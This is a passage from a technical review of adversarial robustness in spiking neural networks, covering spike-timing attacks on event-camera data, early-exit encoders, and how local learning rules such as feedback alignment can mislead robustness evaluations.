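A weak attack also makes adversarial training less effective. Such training for spiking networks typically uses five to ten steps of PGD with the training surrogate, and ASSG finds many adversarial examples that this attack misses. Wang and colleagues conclude that the inner attack is far from optimal and that the field needs a better one. They don't test whether training against ASSG makes networks more robust, and running hundreds of attack steps for every training image would take a great deal of compute.

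One way around the problem is to train the network on larger perturbations before converting it to a spiking one. When Schmolli and colleagues trained the non-spiking VGG-16 on perturbations of 8/255 instead of 2/255, the converted network's accuracy under ensemble PGD rose from 26.1% to 40.0%, while its clean accuracy fell from 89.5% to 83.2%. The attack ran for ten steps per surrogate, so a longer attack with ASSG might lower the 40.0% figure considerably.

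The re-evaluation doesn't show whether spikes themselves help or hurt robustness, because Wang and colleagues didn't attack a non-spiking network for comparison. The adversarially trained non-spiking network of Mądry and colleagues kept about 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, roughly four times the accuracy of the spiking network with plain adversarial training. But the two networks also differ in architecture, and only the non-spiking one was trained with accurate gradients.

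## Spike timing as a protection and as a target

Most of the spiking networks described so far make little use of spike timing. When Bu and colleagues shuffled the order of each neuron's spikes, accuracy barely changed, so their networks mostly relied on how often neurons fire. Two recent papers focus on timing. One describes a defence that arranges the spikes so that the network can answer before most of a perturbation reaches it. The other presents an attack that fools networks by moving spikes in time, without adding or deleting any.

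### Answering early

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Computing Paradigms Enhance Robustness through Spiking Neural Networks*, argue that processing over time is a key source of robustness in spiking networks. Their encoder turns an image into a spike sequence that puts the most task-relevant information first. Early-exit decoding takes the answer before the sequence ends, which limits the influence of later spikes. A training method designed for dependencies over time teaches the network to use spike order. Fusion encoding combines several encodings to balance robustness against accuracy on ordinary images.

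A simplified example shows how an early exit could help. Suppose each pixel sends one spike in one of eight time steps, with brighter pixels firing earlier, and the network outputs its prediction after step three. Each step covers an eighth of the brightness scale, or 0.125. An attacker who can change each pixel's brightness by up to 8/255, about 0.031, can move a spike by at most one step, and only if the pixel's brightness is close to a boundary between steps. Moving a spike from step six to step five doesn't affect the prediction, because both steps come after the exit.

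If brightness values are evenly distributed, an attacker could push about 1,350 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image across one of the seven boundaries, counting values on both sides of each. Only three boundaries matter to a network that stops after step three, which leaves about 580 useful changes. The early exit therefore removes more than half of the attacker's options, but the remaining ones affect the spikes that the network relies on most.

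Ding and colleagues report that spiking networks are up to twice as robust as non-spiking networks on CIFAR-10. Nomura and colleagues similarly reported in 2022 that networks with time-to-first-spike coding can resist adversarial images better than non-spiking ones. But a network that is twice as robust can still be weak, for example if its accuracy under attack is 10% and the non-spiking network's is 5%.

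The real size of the advantage depends on whether the attacker knows the encoding and can differentiate through it. An encoder that rounds brightness to a time step has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack needs a smooth replacement for it. An attacker who ignores the encoder follows the gradient of a different function from the one under attack. The attacker also needs to know when the network produces its output. An attack that raises the loss at the last time step uses part of its perturbation budget to change spikes that an early-exit network never uses.

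A weak attack could produce a twofold difference in measured accuracy without any real robustness, since a stronger attack by Wang and colleagues more than halved the measured accuracy of one adversarially trained network. Running the same gradient attack on spiking and non-spiking networks tends to make the spiking one look more robust, because only the non-spiking one has exact gradients. A fair test would attack the pixels through the encoder, using the loss at the network's output, and add a gradient-free attack such as Square.

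### Counting edits instead of brightness

An event camera's output already consists of spikes, so an attacker doesn't have to go through an encoder. Each event has a time, a position and a polarity, which records whether the pixel became brighter or darker. Researchers usually divide a recording into time bins and build a grid with one entry for each pixel, polarity and bin. The entries are either binary, recording whether any event occurred, or integers, recording how many.

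A per-pixel budget doesn't work on a binary grid, where an entry can only change by a full step from 0 to 1 or back. Any limit below 1, such as 8/255, allows no changes at all, and a limit of 1 lets the attacker rewrite the whole recording. The 8/255 budget that Wang and colleagues used on CIFAR10-DVS frames therefore applies to changes in the frames, not to edits to a list of events. A budget for events has to limit how many the attacker edits, how far the attacker moves them, or both.

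*DVS-Attacks* (Marchisio, Pira and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early set of attacks on event data but did not report how many events they added or removed. Büchel, Lenz and colleagues (2021) criticise this omission in *Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks for Event-based Vision*. Two of the attacks, Dash and Corner, search by brute force, which doesn't scale to large inputs. A third, Frame, adds events at fixed locations, and its perturbations are orders of magnitude larger than those of Büchel and colleagues. Only the fourth, Sparse, uses gradients. In Büchel and colleagues' own implementation, Sparse also needed unreasonably large perturbations, probably because it neither rounds its changes nor keeps them within bounds.

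The SpikeFool attack looks for the fewest input edits that change the network's answer. It approximates the boundary between two classes by a flat surface, finds the nearest point on that surface, and concentrates the change on a few input entries. It then rounds those entries to whole events and repeats this until the network misclassifies the input.

SpikeFool is based on an image attack that takes smaller steps as it approaches the decision boundary. On a spiking network, such a step can be too small to push any neuron over its threshold, so the output does not change and the attack stalls. Without a minimum step size, the attack succeeded on only 12.9% of 100 samples from N-MNIST, a set of MNIST digits recorded with an event camera. With the minimum step and a surrogate better suited to the task, SpikeFool succeeded almost every time. In the best cases, it added fewer than a hundred events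 over 200 milliseconds, according to the journal version of the paper.

Büchel and colleagues also tested the attack on SynSense's Speck2b chip, which has 327,000 neurons, stores weights in 8 bits, and processes events as they arrive instead of in time bins. They computed the attacks in simulation and sent the altered recordings to the chip, leaving out the few deletions for simplicity. On 777 DVS Gesture samples, the attack succeeded 93.3% of the time in simulation and 88.1% on the chip. The chip can slightly change the order in which it processes events, and the attack still usually worked, so it doesn't depend on reproducing the simulated timing exactly.

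SpikeFool needs the whole recording before it can compute its edits, so it cannot attack a live camera. Büchel and colleagues therefore also trained adversarial patches, which are small regions of events that push the network towards a chosen class regardless of the original gesture.

### Moving spikes without adding or deleting any

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Time Is All It Takes*, consider a more limited attacker, who can only move spikes to other time bins. Each spike keeps its pixel, polarity and size, and two spikes from the same pixel and polarity can't share a bin. The number of spikes at each pixel therefore stays the same, so a monitor that checks firing rates would not detect the attack.

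If $\delta_i$ is the number of bins by which spike $i$ moves, the three budgets are

$$\max_i |\delta_i| \le B_\infty, \qquad \sum_i |\delta_i| \le B_1, \qquad \#\{i : \delta_i \neq 0\} \le B_0$$

The first limits how far any one spike can move, the second limits the total shift across all spikes, and the third limits the number of spikes moved. Moving one spike from bin 2 to bin 7 uses five units of total shift but counts as one moved spike.

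A jitter budget of one bin is much looser than it looks, because it lets the attacker move nearly every spike in a recording. On DVS Gesture, 4,000 spikes are 2.45% of a recording, so the whole recording contains about 163,000. Moving nearly all of them by one bin gives a total shift up to 20 times the largest total-shift budget in the main tests.

Yu and colleagues argue that the attack is realistic because event cameras have timing noise. This is doubtful for the bins they used. An N-MNIST recording lasts 300 milliseconds, so with ten bins each one covers 30 milliseconds, while event cameras resolve time to about a microsecond. A timing error of one millisecond would move only about 3% of spikes into a given neighbouring bin. The attack better represents someone who can edit the recording before it reaches the network.

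### Searching for the right shifts

Shifts are whole numbers, so there is no gradient with respect to them. The attack instead learns a score for every possible move of every spike. For a spike $i$ and a move $u$, the scores $\phi$ become probabilities:

$$\pi_{i,u} = \frac{e^{\phi_{i,u}}}{\sum_v e^{\phi_{i,v}}}$$

Each round then works as follows:

1. Build a "soft" recording in which every spike is spread over its possible bins according to these probabilities.
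2. Build a real recording by sorting all moves by probability and accepting them from the top, as long as the target bin is free and the budget allows it. Spikes without an accepted move stay where they are.
3. Run the network on the real recording and compute the loss.
4. Backpropagate through the soft recording to find which scores would raise the loss.
5. Move each score by a fixed step in that direction, as PGD does with pixels.

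With a jitter budget of one bin, a spike in bin 5 starts with a one-third probability of being placed in each of bins 4, 5 and 6. If the gradient favours bin 6 and disfavours the other two, one step changes the scores to −1, −1 and +1 and raises the probability of bin 6 to 79%. The soft recording then contains 0.79 of a spike in bin 6, which no camera could output, but the network only classifies real recordings.

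The attack again uses BPDA, with the real recording on the forward pass and the soft one on the backward pass. It now depends on two approximations, one for the retiming and one for the network's own spikes. Extra penalties apply when the soft recording has several spikes in one bin or exceeds the budget.

Yu and colleagues attacked VGGSNN, a spiking VGG network, on integer grids from DVS Gesture. With a total-shift budget of 16,000, the full attack succeeded on 79.1% of recordings, but removing the budget penalty reduced this to 42.4%.

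### Success rates

The table shows attack success in per cent on binary grids with ten time bins, counting only recordings that the network classified correctly before the attack. The total-shift budgets are 500, 750 and 1,000 bins on N-MNIST and 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 bins on the other datasets. The budgets for the number of moved spikes are 200, 300 and 400 on N-MNIST and 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 on the other datasets. SpikingResformer is a spiking version of the transformer architecture.

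| Network | Jitter of 1 bin | Total shift | Moved spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **N-MNIST** | | | |
| ConvNet | 100 | 58.9 / 99.9 / 100 | 13.0 / 53.1 / 98.5 |
| ResNet18 | 100 | 69.2 / 97.4 / 100 | 78.9 / 100 / 100 |
| VGGSNN | 98.9 | 26.4 / 65.5 / 94.7 | 18.3 / 81.8 / 99.8 |
| **DVS Gesture** | | | |
| ResNet18 | 98.9 | 52.6 / 84.7 / 99.6 | 27.7 / 67.9 / 98.5 |
| VGGSNN | 96.4 | 53.3 / 89.8 / 98.5 | 55.8 / 87.2 / 98.9 |
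| SpikingResformer | 92.1 | 64.4 / 87.3 / 98.4 | 43.8 / 90.9 / 99.2 |
| **CIFAR10-DVS** | | | |
| ResNet18 | 100 | 51.0 / 77.0 / 97.0 | 26.0 / 42.0 / 80.0 |
| VGGSNN | 100 | 47.0 / 72.0 / 98.0 | 25.0 / 46.0 / 73.0 |
| SpikingResformer | 100 | 84.0 / 100 / 100 | 52.0 / 92.0 / 100 |

On DVS Gesture, moving 2,000 spikes, about 1.2% of the recording, fooled SpikingResformer 90.9% of the time. The CIFAR10-DVS figures are less precise because they come from only 100 recordings per network.

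These results are compatible with the shuffling experiment of Bu and colleagues, which changed spike timing at random inside the network, whereas Yu and colleagues choose the shifts at the input. Random changes in timing mostly cancel, as random noise on pixels does, so a network can appear insensitive to timing when spikes are shuffled and still be easy to fool with chosen shifts.

Finer time bins weaken the attack when the number of spikes it can move stays fixed. For VGGSNN on DVS Gesture, the success rate of an attack that moved 4,000 spikes fell from 98.9% with 10 bins to 48.0% with 20 and 13.3% with 40. A finer binary grid has more active entries, so 4,000 moves affect a smaller share of them. The network therefore isn't necessarily more robust to an attacker who can edit the same fraction of the recording.

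Integer grids were also harder to attack. For ResNet18 on DVS Gesture, attacks with a total shift of 8,000 succeeded on 99.6% of binary recordings and 65.4% of integer ones. A binary grid is an integer grid with every nonzero count set to one, so the attacker has the same moves in both. Yu and colleagues suggest that networks trained on binary grids rely on whether a bin contains a spike, and that their potentials sit closer to the threshold. They support this with upper limits on how far a shift can change the potentials, but a smaller upper limit for integer grids doesn't prove that the actual changes are smaller. Another possible explanation is that the attack's search works less well on integer grids.

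### Retiming compared with adding and deleting

Yu and colleagues compared their retiming attack with SpikeFool and with a sparse attack by Lun and colleagues, both of which can add and delete spikes. With 4,000 changes to VGGSNN on DVS Gesture, retiming succeeded on 98.9% of recordings, the attack by Lun and colleagues on 85.0%, and SpikeFool on 25.5%. With 2,000 changes to ResNet18 on CIFAR10-DVS, retiming was the least successful, at 42.0%, compared with 83.0% for SpikeFool and 91.0% for the attack by Lun and colleagues.

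The comparison favours retiming, because moving a spike counts as one change but alters two entries of the grid. A fairer comparison is 2,000 moves against 4,000 additions and deletions. On DVS Gesture, retiming's success rate on VGGSNN is then 87.2%, still slightly higher than the 85.0% for Lun and colleagues' attack, but on ResNet18 it is lower, at 67.9% against 91.2%.

This count also shows that SpikeFool searched poorly on VGGSNN. Every move amounts to one deletion and one addition, so an ideal attacker with 4,000 edits could do anything that an attacker with 2,000 moves can. Yet SpikeFool reached only 25.5%, while 2,000 moves were enough for 87.2%. SpikeFool had succeeded almost every time on the networks of Büchel and colleagues, so even an attack with a good record can make a new network look much more robust than it is.

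### Are spiking networks more exposed?

Retiming also fools non-spiking networks. On N-MNIST, Yu and colleagues optimised one attack against six networks together, three spiking and three non-spiking with matching architectures. On binary grids with a total shift of 500, it succeeded on 28% to 51% of recordings for the spiking networks and 93% to 97% for the non-spiking ones. With 200 moved spikes, the non-spiking networks were still easier to fool, but only slightly.

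Yu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that timing attacks are more effective against spiking networks. One test supports this conclusion. When the attack had to stay within all three budgets at once, it fooled the spiking ResNet18 on 93.0% of binary recordings and the non-spiking version on 71.6%.

Neither result settles the comparison, partly because the attack worked better on some networks than on others. On integer grids, its success against the non-spiking ResNet18 fell from 73.1% to 54.7% as the total-shift budget doubled from 500 to 1,000, a sign that the attack may be faulty. Classifiers of event data in general seem vulnerable to retiming, and these experiments don't show that spiking networks are more so.

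### Training and filtering against retiming

Adversarial training with retimed recordings gives limited protection and greatly reduces clean accuracy. On integer grids from DVS Gesture, training VGGSNN against a total shift of 8,000 lowered its clean accuracy from 94.8% to 68.8%. Under that same attack, the trained network was 54.5% accurate, compared with about 43% for the undefended network. But under a total shift of 2,000, the undefended network was about 81% accurate and the trained one 64.6%. On binary grids, the trained network had 48.3% accuracy on clean data and 6.3% under attack.

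Training on retimed spikes still worked better than training on changes to event values. Averaged over nine retiming attacks, the attack success rate was 20.1% against the network trained on total shifts. Against the networks trained on changes to event values, it ranged from 30.7% to 37.5%, with clean accuracies between 64% and 78%.

Filters that remove camera noise gave little useful protection. One filter drops an event if the same pixel fired shortly before. When it was applied with a probability of 20%, the clean accuracy of VGGSNN on binary grids fell from 95.1% to 49.0%, and the attack with 4,000 moved spikes still succeeded on 87.2% of the recordings that the network classified correctly. Strong spatial smoothing, which averages each pixel with its neighbours, reduced the attack's success rate to 3.0%, but clean accuracy fell to 22.9%.

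### Who sets the spike times

With the early-exit method of Ding and colleagues, the attacker changes the image and the encoder determines the spike times. An attacker with a small budget can then move only some of the spikes, and none of them far. In the work of Yu and colleagues, the attacker sets the spike times directly. So an encoder could protect a network against the first attacker but not the second.

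The encoder's protection may also be weaker than it appears. In the simplified example, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 could still usefully move about 580 spikes in a CIFAR-10 image, or 19% of the total. On N-MNIST, attacks that moved 300 spikes, about 11% of a recording, succeeded against the three networks between 53% and 100% of the time. The two cases aren't equivalent, because the N-MNIST attacker could move each spike to any bin, while the encoder allows a shift of only one step. But the encoder still leaves too many movable spikes to rule out an attack.

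On event data, an early exit could even help the attacker, though Yu and colleagues didn't test networks that answer early. If a network with ten time bins answers after the third, delaying a spike from the third bin to the fourth has the same effect as deleting it, although the full recording still contains every spike. With a jitter budget of one bin, the attacker could do this to every spike in the third bin whose pixel has a free place in the fourth. If the spikes are spread evenly over time, that is up to a third of the spikes the network would otherwise receive before answering.

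## Local learning rules and why they might change vulnerability

Nearly all the spiking networks described so far learned their weights through backpropagation, either directly or before conversion. A local learning rule could make a network look more robust in two ways. It could produce weights that make the network less sensitive to small input changes. Or it could leave the network just as easy to fool but mislead an attacker who reuses the rule's own backward calculation. Telling these apart requires knowing what signals each rule sends backwards through the network.

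### Why backpropagation seems implausible in a brain

The best-known objection to backpropagation as a model of the brain is that it requires weight transport. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$ on the forward pass, and backpropagation multiplies the error by the transpose of $W$ on the way back. Akrout, Wilson and colleagues (2019) point out in *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* that synapses in the brain's forward and feedback paths are physically separate. No known mechanism would keep the weights of one set equal to the transpose of the other.

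*Benchmarking Spiking Neural Network Learning Methods with Varying Locality* (Lin, Lu et al., 2024) lists further objections to BPTT as a model of learning in the brain. The error has to travel from the output through every layer, whereas biological networks seem to learn from local signals. Neuroscientists haven't directly observed the brain calculating gradients and passing them backwards. BPTT also needs a stored history of every neuron, which is hard to imagine in a brain.

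Each local rule removes some of these requirements. The more it removes, the less its backward calculation resembles the gradient that an attacker needs.

### The rules in order of locality

Four of the rules share one update and differ only in the error signal that reaches each layer. Let $q^l[t]$ be the signal that reaches the spikes of layer $l$ at step $t$. With $g$ as the surrogate derivative, and leaving out the reset, the update is

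$$\delta^l[t] = g(U^l[t]-\theta)\odot q^l[t] + \beta\,\delta^l[t+1]$$

$$\Delta W^l = -\eta\sum_t \delta^l[t]\,\big(S^{l-1}[t]\big)^\top$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The term with $\beta$ carries the error back in time. In the table, which follows the definitions of Lin and Sengupta, $B$ and $G$ are fixed random matrices and $e$ is the error at the network's output.

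| Rule | Signal $q^l$ | What the layer needs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | $(W^{l+1})^\top\delta^{l+1}$ | The next layer's error and weights |
| Feedback alignment (FA) | $B^{l+1}\delta^{l+1}$ | The next layer's error |
| Direct feedback alignment (DFA) | $B^l e$ | The output error |
| Local error (LE) | $(G^l)^\top e^l$ | The correct label |

FA removes weight transport but still passes the error through every layer. DFA sends the output error straight to each layer, so no layer has to wait for the one above it. Its matrices are also smaller. Lin and Sengupta's CIFAR-10 network has two fully connected layers of 1,000 neurons each. FA needs a feedback matrix with a million entries between these layers, while DFA needs only 10,000 to connect the ten outputs to a layer of 1,000.

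LE does not use the output error. It attaches a random readout $y^l = G^l S^l$ to each layer, compares it with the label, and trains the layer to reduce the resulting error $e^l$. The readout matrix $G^l$ stays fixed, so the layer must learn to produce spikes that $G^l$ maps to the correct class.

All four rules, as written above, still need the stored history. E-prop replaces it with an eligibility trace, a running record of how much a connection has recently contributed to the potential of the receiving neuron. For a connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, and again leaving out the reset,

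$$E_{ji}[t] = \beta\,E_{ji}[t-1] + S_i[t]$$

$$\Delta W_{ji} = -\eta\sum_t z_j[t]\;g(U_j[t]-\theta)\;E_{ji}[t]$$

Here $z_j$ is a learning signal that measures how the neuron's output affects the loss. (Lin and colleagues print the update without the minus sign or $g$, but the chain rule requires both.) With a decay of 0.5 and input spikes at steps 1 and 3, the trace takes the values 1, 0.5, 1.25 and 0.625. The neuron can calculate the trace as spikes arrive, without storing past spikes.

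In a layer without recurrent connections, the trace produces exactly the same update as the formula that runs backwards in time, given the same error signals, because both add up the same products in a different order. E-prop's approximation is in the learning signal, which it sends directly from the output, as DFA does. This signal misses the later effects of a spike that pass through other neurons. The version that Lin and colleagues describe uses symmetric weights for this path, which improves performance but brings back weight transport.

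Deep Continuous Local Learning (DECOLLE) combines a trace with a separate loss for each layer:

$$\Delta W^l_{ji}[t] = -\eta\,\frac{\partial L^l[t]}{\partial S^l_j[t]}\;g(U^l_j[t]-\theta)\;P^l_i[t], \qquad \frac{\partial L^l}{\partial W^m} = 0 \;\text{ for } m \neq l$$

$L^l$ is the loss of a random readout, as in LE, and $P^l_i$ is the trace of input $i$. In the second equation, each layer's loss affects only that layer's weights. DECOLLE also neglects the effect of a neuron's own past spikes on its potential. Since the formula uses nothing from later time steps, the network can learn while the input is still arriving.

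Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) is the local rule furthest from backpropagation. In its usual form, a connection grows stronger when the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, and weaker when it fires shortly after. The rule uses only those two spike times, with no loss or error signal, so an attacker cannot reuse a backward path from training and has to build one from the forward weights.

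### How random feedback can train a network

Akrout and colleagues explain that a network can learn from errors multiplied by random numbers because training makes the forward matrices roughly proportional to the transposes of the feedback matrices.

A simplified calculation, without activation functions, shows how. Take a trainable hidden layer with output $y$, the weights $W$ above it, a feedback matrix $B$, and an error $\delta$ at the layer above. FA sends the hidden layer the signal $B\delta$, and the hidden layer's weights change so as to shift $y$ by about $-cB\delta$, where $c$ is a small positive number. The next update of $W$ is $-\eta\,\delta y^\top$. If the error hasn't changed much, the shift in $y$ contributes

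$$-\eta\,\delta\,(-cB\delta)^\top = \eta c\,\delta\delta^\top B^\top$$

The overlap of this contribution with $B^\top$ is $\eta c\,\|B\delta\|^2$, which is never negative, so $W$ drifts towards $B^\top$ over many updates. *Align, then memorise* (2021) finds that learning with random feedback in shallow networks starts with this kind of alignment phase.

Alignment is often far from complete. Researchers measure it as the angle between a feedback matrix and the transposed forward matrix, each flattened into a vector. At 0° the two differ only by a positive scale factor, and at 90° they are orthogonal. In the FA networks that Akrout and colleagues trained on ImageNet, the angle stayed above 80° in most layers.

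### The same network under two gradients

A small example separates the network from the gradient. Suppose a network has two input pixels, a hidden layer of two linear neurons, and one output score:

$$\text{score} = w\cdot(Wx), \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ -0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \quad w = (1,-1), \quad x = (0.2,\,0.3)$$

The hidden layer outputs (0.35, 0.2), so the score is 0.15. A positive score is correct, so an attacker who may change each pixel by 0.1 wants to push it below zero.

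The forward-weight gradient is the input gradient computed by passing the error back through the network's own forward weights, whatever rule trained them. An attacker who instead reuses FA's backward path replaces $w$ with a fixed feedback vector, here (0.9, −0.1). This vector is about 39° from $w$, a much closer alignment than in the ImageNet networks. With either vector, the attacker then passes the signal through the transpose of $W$ and takes one signed step.

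| | Forward weights | Feedback vector |
|---|---|---|
| Vector sent back from the output | (1, −1) | (0.9, −0.1) |
| Computed gradient of the score | (1.5, −0.5) | (0.95, 0.35) |
| Input after the step | (0.1, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.2) |
| Score after the step | −0.05, wrong | 0.05, still correct |

The network is identical in both columns. The feedback vector gives the wrong sign for the second pixel, so the attacker lowers that pixel, although raising it would have reduced the score. The score falls by 0.1 instead of 0.2.

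An evaluator who used the feedback vector would conclude that the attack needs a budget of just over 0.15, when just over 0.075 is enough, so the network would look twice as robust as it is. More attack steps wouldn't correct the mistake, because the score is linear and every step would repeat the same wrong sign.

Large budgets reveal the fault in this case. If pixels can't go below zero, the feedback attack reaches the input (0, 0.1) and a score of −0.05 with a budget of 0.2, but reaches (0, 0) and a score of zero with a budget of 0.3. The larger budget does less damage, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. An evaluator who stopped at 0.2 would see nothing unusual, because each increase up to that point does more damage.

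With many pixels, a signed step along a gradient that is off by an angle $\varphi$ achieves a share $\cos\varphi$ of the full effect, if the entries of the two gradients behave like correlated normal variables and the score is close to linear. At 39° that share is 78%. The two-pixel example lost half because a single wrong sign matters more with so few pixels. At 80° the share is 17%, so an attack with a budget of 8/255 would do about as much damage as a correct attack with 1.4/255.

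A feedback signal is also least accurate at the pixels, because they are furthest from the output and errors accumulate on the way back. Akrout and colleagues show this with the weight mirror, their method for learning feedback weights. At intervals, one layer fires random noise, and the feedback weights adjust to the correlation between that noise and the next layer's response. If the noise $x$ has variance $\sigma^2$ and the response is $Wx$, the average of $x(Wx)^\top$ is $\sigma^2W^\top$, which is the required matrix up to scale. In a ResNet-50, weight mirrors kept the angle between the feedback weights and $W^\top$ below 12° in every layer, but the angles between the resulting error signals and the correct ones reached 25° and grew towards the input.

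As with surrogate gradients, training tolerates such errors better than an attack does. With FA, the forward weights also adapt to the feedback during training, but they no longer change when the network is attacked.

DFA and LE also create a problem unrelated to angles, because each layer receives its own signal and no chain of signals runs from the output back to the pixels. With DFA, the signal that reaches the pixels goes from the output directly to the first layer, skipping the layers between. With LE, it comes only from the first layer's own loss. Even if that gradient is exact, it shows how to increase the error of the first layer's random readout, which the network doesn't use to produce its answer. The same applies to DECOLLE, which sets all gradients between layers to zero.

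### The first layer

In the example, the attacker still had the correct first-layer weights. An implementation of FA that also puts a random matrix there would mislead the attacker much more.

A feedback matrix becomes aligned with the forward weights because it shapes the output of the trainable layer below, and that output in turn shapes the forward weights. The first layer has only the image below it, which training doesn't change. The weight updates never use the signal $B^1\delta^1$ that the first layer would send to the pixels, so ordinary training would produce exactly the same network whatever random numbers $B^1$ contained. Any agreement between $B^1$ and the forward weights $W^1$ would therefore be a coincidence.

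If a random matrix replaced $W^\top$ in the example, with each entry equally likely to be positive or negative, all four combinations of signs would be equally likely. The score after the step would be −0.05, 0.05, 0.25 or 0.35, with an average of 0.15, the same as without an attack. Only the first score would fool the network, and the last two would make its answer more secure. With thousands of pixels and an unstructured matrix, the computed gradient would almost always be close to 90° from the correct one, and the attack would be about as harmful as random noise of the same size. Convolutional layers reuse a small set of weights across the image, so the angle would vary more by chance in them.

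Published code shows how such a matrix can enter an attack unnoticed. Frenkel and Lefebvre (2019), in *module.py*, provide a wrapper that turns an ordinary layer into an FA layer. It works as follows:

1. The wrapper checks whether the layer's input requires a gradient.
2. If it does, the wrapper intercepts the backward pass and replaces the gradient sent to that input with the layer's output gradient multiplied by a fixed random matrix.
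3. If it doesn't, the wrapper runs the layer unchanged.

During training, programs normally don't request a gradient for raw images, so a wrapped first layer takes the third route and doesn't use its random matrix. An FGSM or PGD attack has to request that gradient, so the matrix is first used when someone tests the network's robustness.

The same file handles DFA differently. It seems to replace the error signal between layers but leave each layer's own backward calculation unchanged. If so, a DFA gradient would reach the pixels through the true $W^1$, and two networks could differ in measured robustness because of how a programmer implemented the feedback.

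BioTorch, a library of feedback alignment methods, may have the same property. *Benchmarking the Accuracy and Robustness of Feedback Alignment Algorithms* (Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout, 2021) introduces the library with a sample model whose first layer is a feedback layer. The sample's feedback weights copy the signs of the forward weights. An FA layer in the same position would lack even this agreement if it sends its random signal on to the pixels.

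An unaligned first layer may explain part of the robustness reported for FA, but this is an inference from the training rule and from code of this kind, not a measured result. An evaluator could easily test it by restoring the true $W^1$ in the backward pass, leaving all other feedback matrices as they are, and measuring how much stronger the attack becomes.

Adversarial training is an exception to the argument. If it generates its examples through the feedback path, $B^1$ determines which perturbations the network trains on, so the forward weights come to depend on $B^1$. The network would then learn to resist perturbations in directions that a competent attacker has no reason to choose.

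### Reasons to expect a real difference

Local learning could also produce networks that are harder to fool. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout suggest that noise in the feedback could make white-box attacks less effective, but this explanation concerns the backward path. If the network itself is more robust, its advantage should remain when the attacker uses the forward weights and when the attack uses no gradients. Under Square, a gradient-free attack, their FA and DFA networks did no better than networks trained with backpropagation.

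For a score that is close to linear, the smallest budget that fools the network is

$$\varepsilon_{\min} \approx \frac{\text{score}}{\|\nabla_x\,\text{score}\|_1}$$

with the forward-weight gradient in the denominator. In the example this is 0.15/2, or 0.075. A learning rule makes the network more robust only if it raises this ratio. For spiking networks the formula is a rough guide, since their gradients are approximations, but it helps in judging the arguments for a real difference.

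**Layer-wise losses.** LE and DECOLLE train every layer to separate the classes by itself. If an early layer already keeps the classes far apart, later layers need to amplify less, which could limit the growth of a perturbation. But nothing in a layer's loss penalises sensitivity, and an early layer that has to classify alone may rely on simple features that are easy to disturb. To support the claim that layer-wise losses limit this growth, researchers would have to measure how much a forward-weight attack changes each layer, relative to the distance between classes, and find less growth across layers than in a network trained with backpropagation. They would also need a control network trained with the same layer-wise losses but full backpropagation. If the control were equally robust, the robustness would be due to the losses rather than the locality of the learning rule.

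Training with random feedback matrices, as in feedback alignment, might lead to features that backpropagation wouldn't find. The theoretical evidence is mixed. *Implicit Regularization in Feedback Alignment Learning Mechanisms for Neural Networks* derives a conservation law that links changes in the weights to an implicit regularisation, a constraint on the solution that isn't written into the loss. But *Layer-Wise Feedback Alignment Is Conserved in Deep Neural Networks* concludes that feedback alignment has implicit biases similar to those of gradient descent, in which case the two might arrive at similar networks.

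Lin and colleagues compare representations with centered kernel alignment, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when two layers respond to the same set of inputs in more similar ways. A low value would show that two learning rules had produced different features, but not that either set was harder to disturb. To show that the locally trained network's features were harder to disturb, one would have to give both networks the same perturbed images, crafted on neither network, and find that the locally trained network's responses changed less.

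**Small weights** limit how much a layer can stretch a perturbation, so a rule that keeps them small might help. But weight size alone is a poor measure of robustness. Halving $w$ in the example halves both the score and its gradient, so the attacker still needs a budget of 0.075. Smaller weights do change the outcome in a spiking network, because its threshold is fixed, but they do so partly by silencing neurons. In the first table of the report, halving an input of 0.62 to 0.31 would stop the neuron from firing.

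The evidence doesn't show that local rules keep weights small. When Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout trained a 56-layer ResNet using DFA and plain stochastic gradient descent, the forward weights of the first layers grew far larger than the feedback weights. They attribute this to DFA sending the output error directly to early layers at full strength, whereas backpropagation would have shrunk it on the way. The effect did not appear with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. The large weights may not have made the network more sensitive, because ResNets normally use batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's output and cancels the overall size of the weights before it. A convincing result would be a smaller forward-weight gradient relative to the score, not just smaller weights.

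Locally trained networks have lower clean accuracy, which could itself make them harder to fool, because accuracy often trades off against robustness. In the extreme case, a network gives the same answer for every image, so no perturbation can change its answer, but its clean accuracy on ten equally common classes is 10%. A network that has learned less may similarly depend on fewer details of the image, leaving an attacker less to exploit.

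Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout interpret their white-box results this way, noting that their more accurate networks were less robust. Their ResNet-20 trained with FA misclassified about 30% of CIFAR-10 test images, roughly three times as many as with backpropagation. But a misleading backward path would produce the same ordering, because rules with less accurate feedback produce less accurate networks and also give the attacker a worse gradient.

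A control experiment could separate the two explanations by stopping backpropagation early, when the network matches the FA network's clean accuracy, and attacking both networks with forward-weight gradients. If the two were equally robust, training less would be enough to produce the effect. Something about the learning rule itself would have to explain the difference if the FA network were still more robust.

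Rules with better feedback offer another way to test whether apparent robustness comes from a misleading backward path. If it does, the robustness should shrink as the feedback improves, provided that the attacker also has accurate weights for the first layer. Weight mirrors avoid weight transport and still learn ImageNet almost as well as backpropagation. DFA with fixed feedback matrices fails on deep convolutional networks, so *Scaling Direct Feedback Learning with Jacobian Alignment Guarantees* introduces GrAPE, a variant that adjusts each layer's matrix to match an estimate of the true derivatives.

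## Feedback alignment in non-spiking networks

The claim that random feedback makes networks harder to fool began with non-spiking image classifiers. Akrout (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks without Weight Transport*, compared networks trained with feedback alignment (FA) and with backpropagation. Akrout suspected that FA's gradients would be too inaccurate for a successful attack. That prediction is about the attack, but the paper's abstract concludes that the network itself can gain "actual robustness" from training with FA.

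### The 2019 experiment

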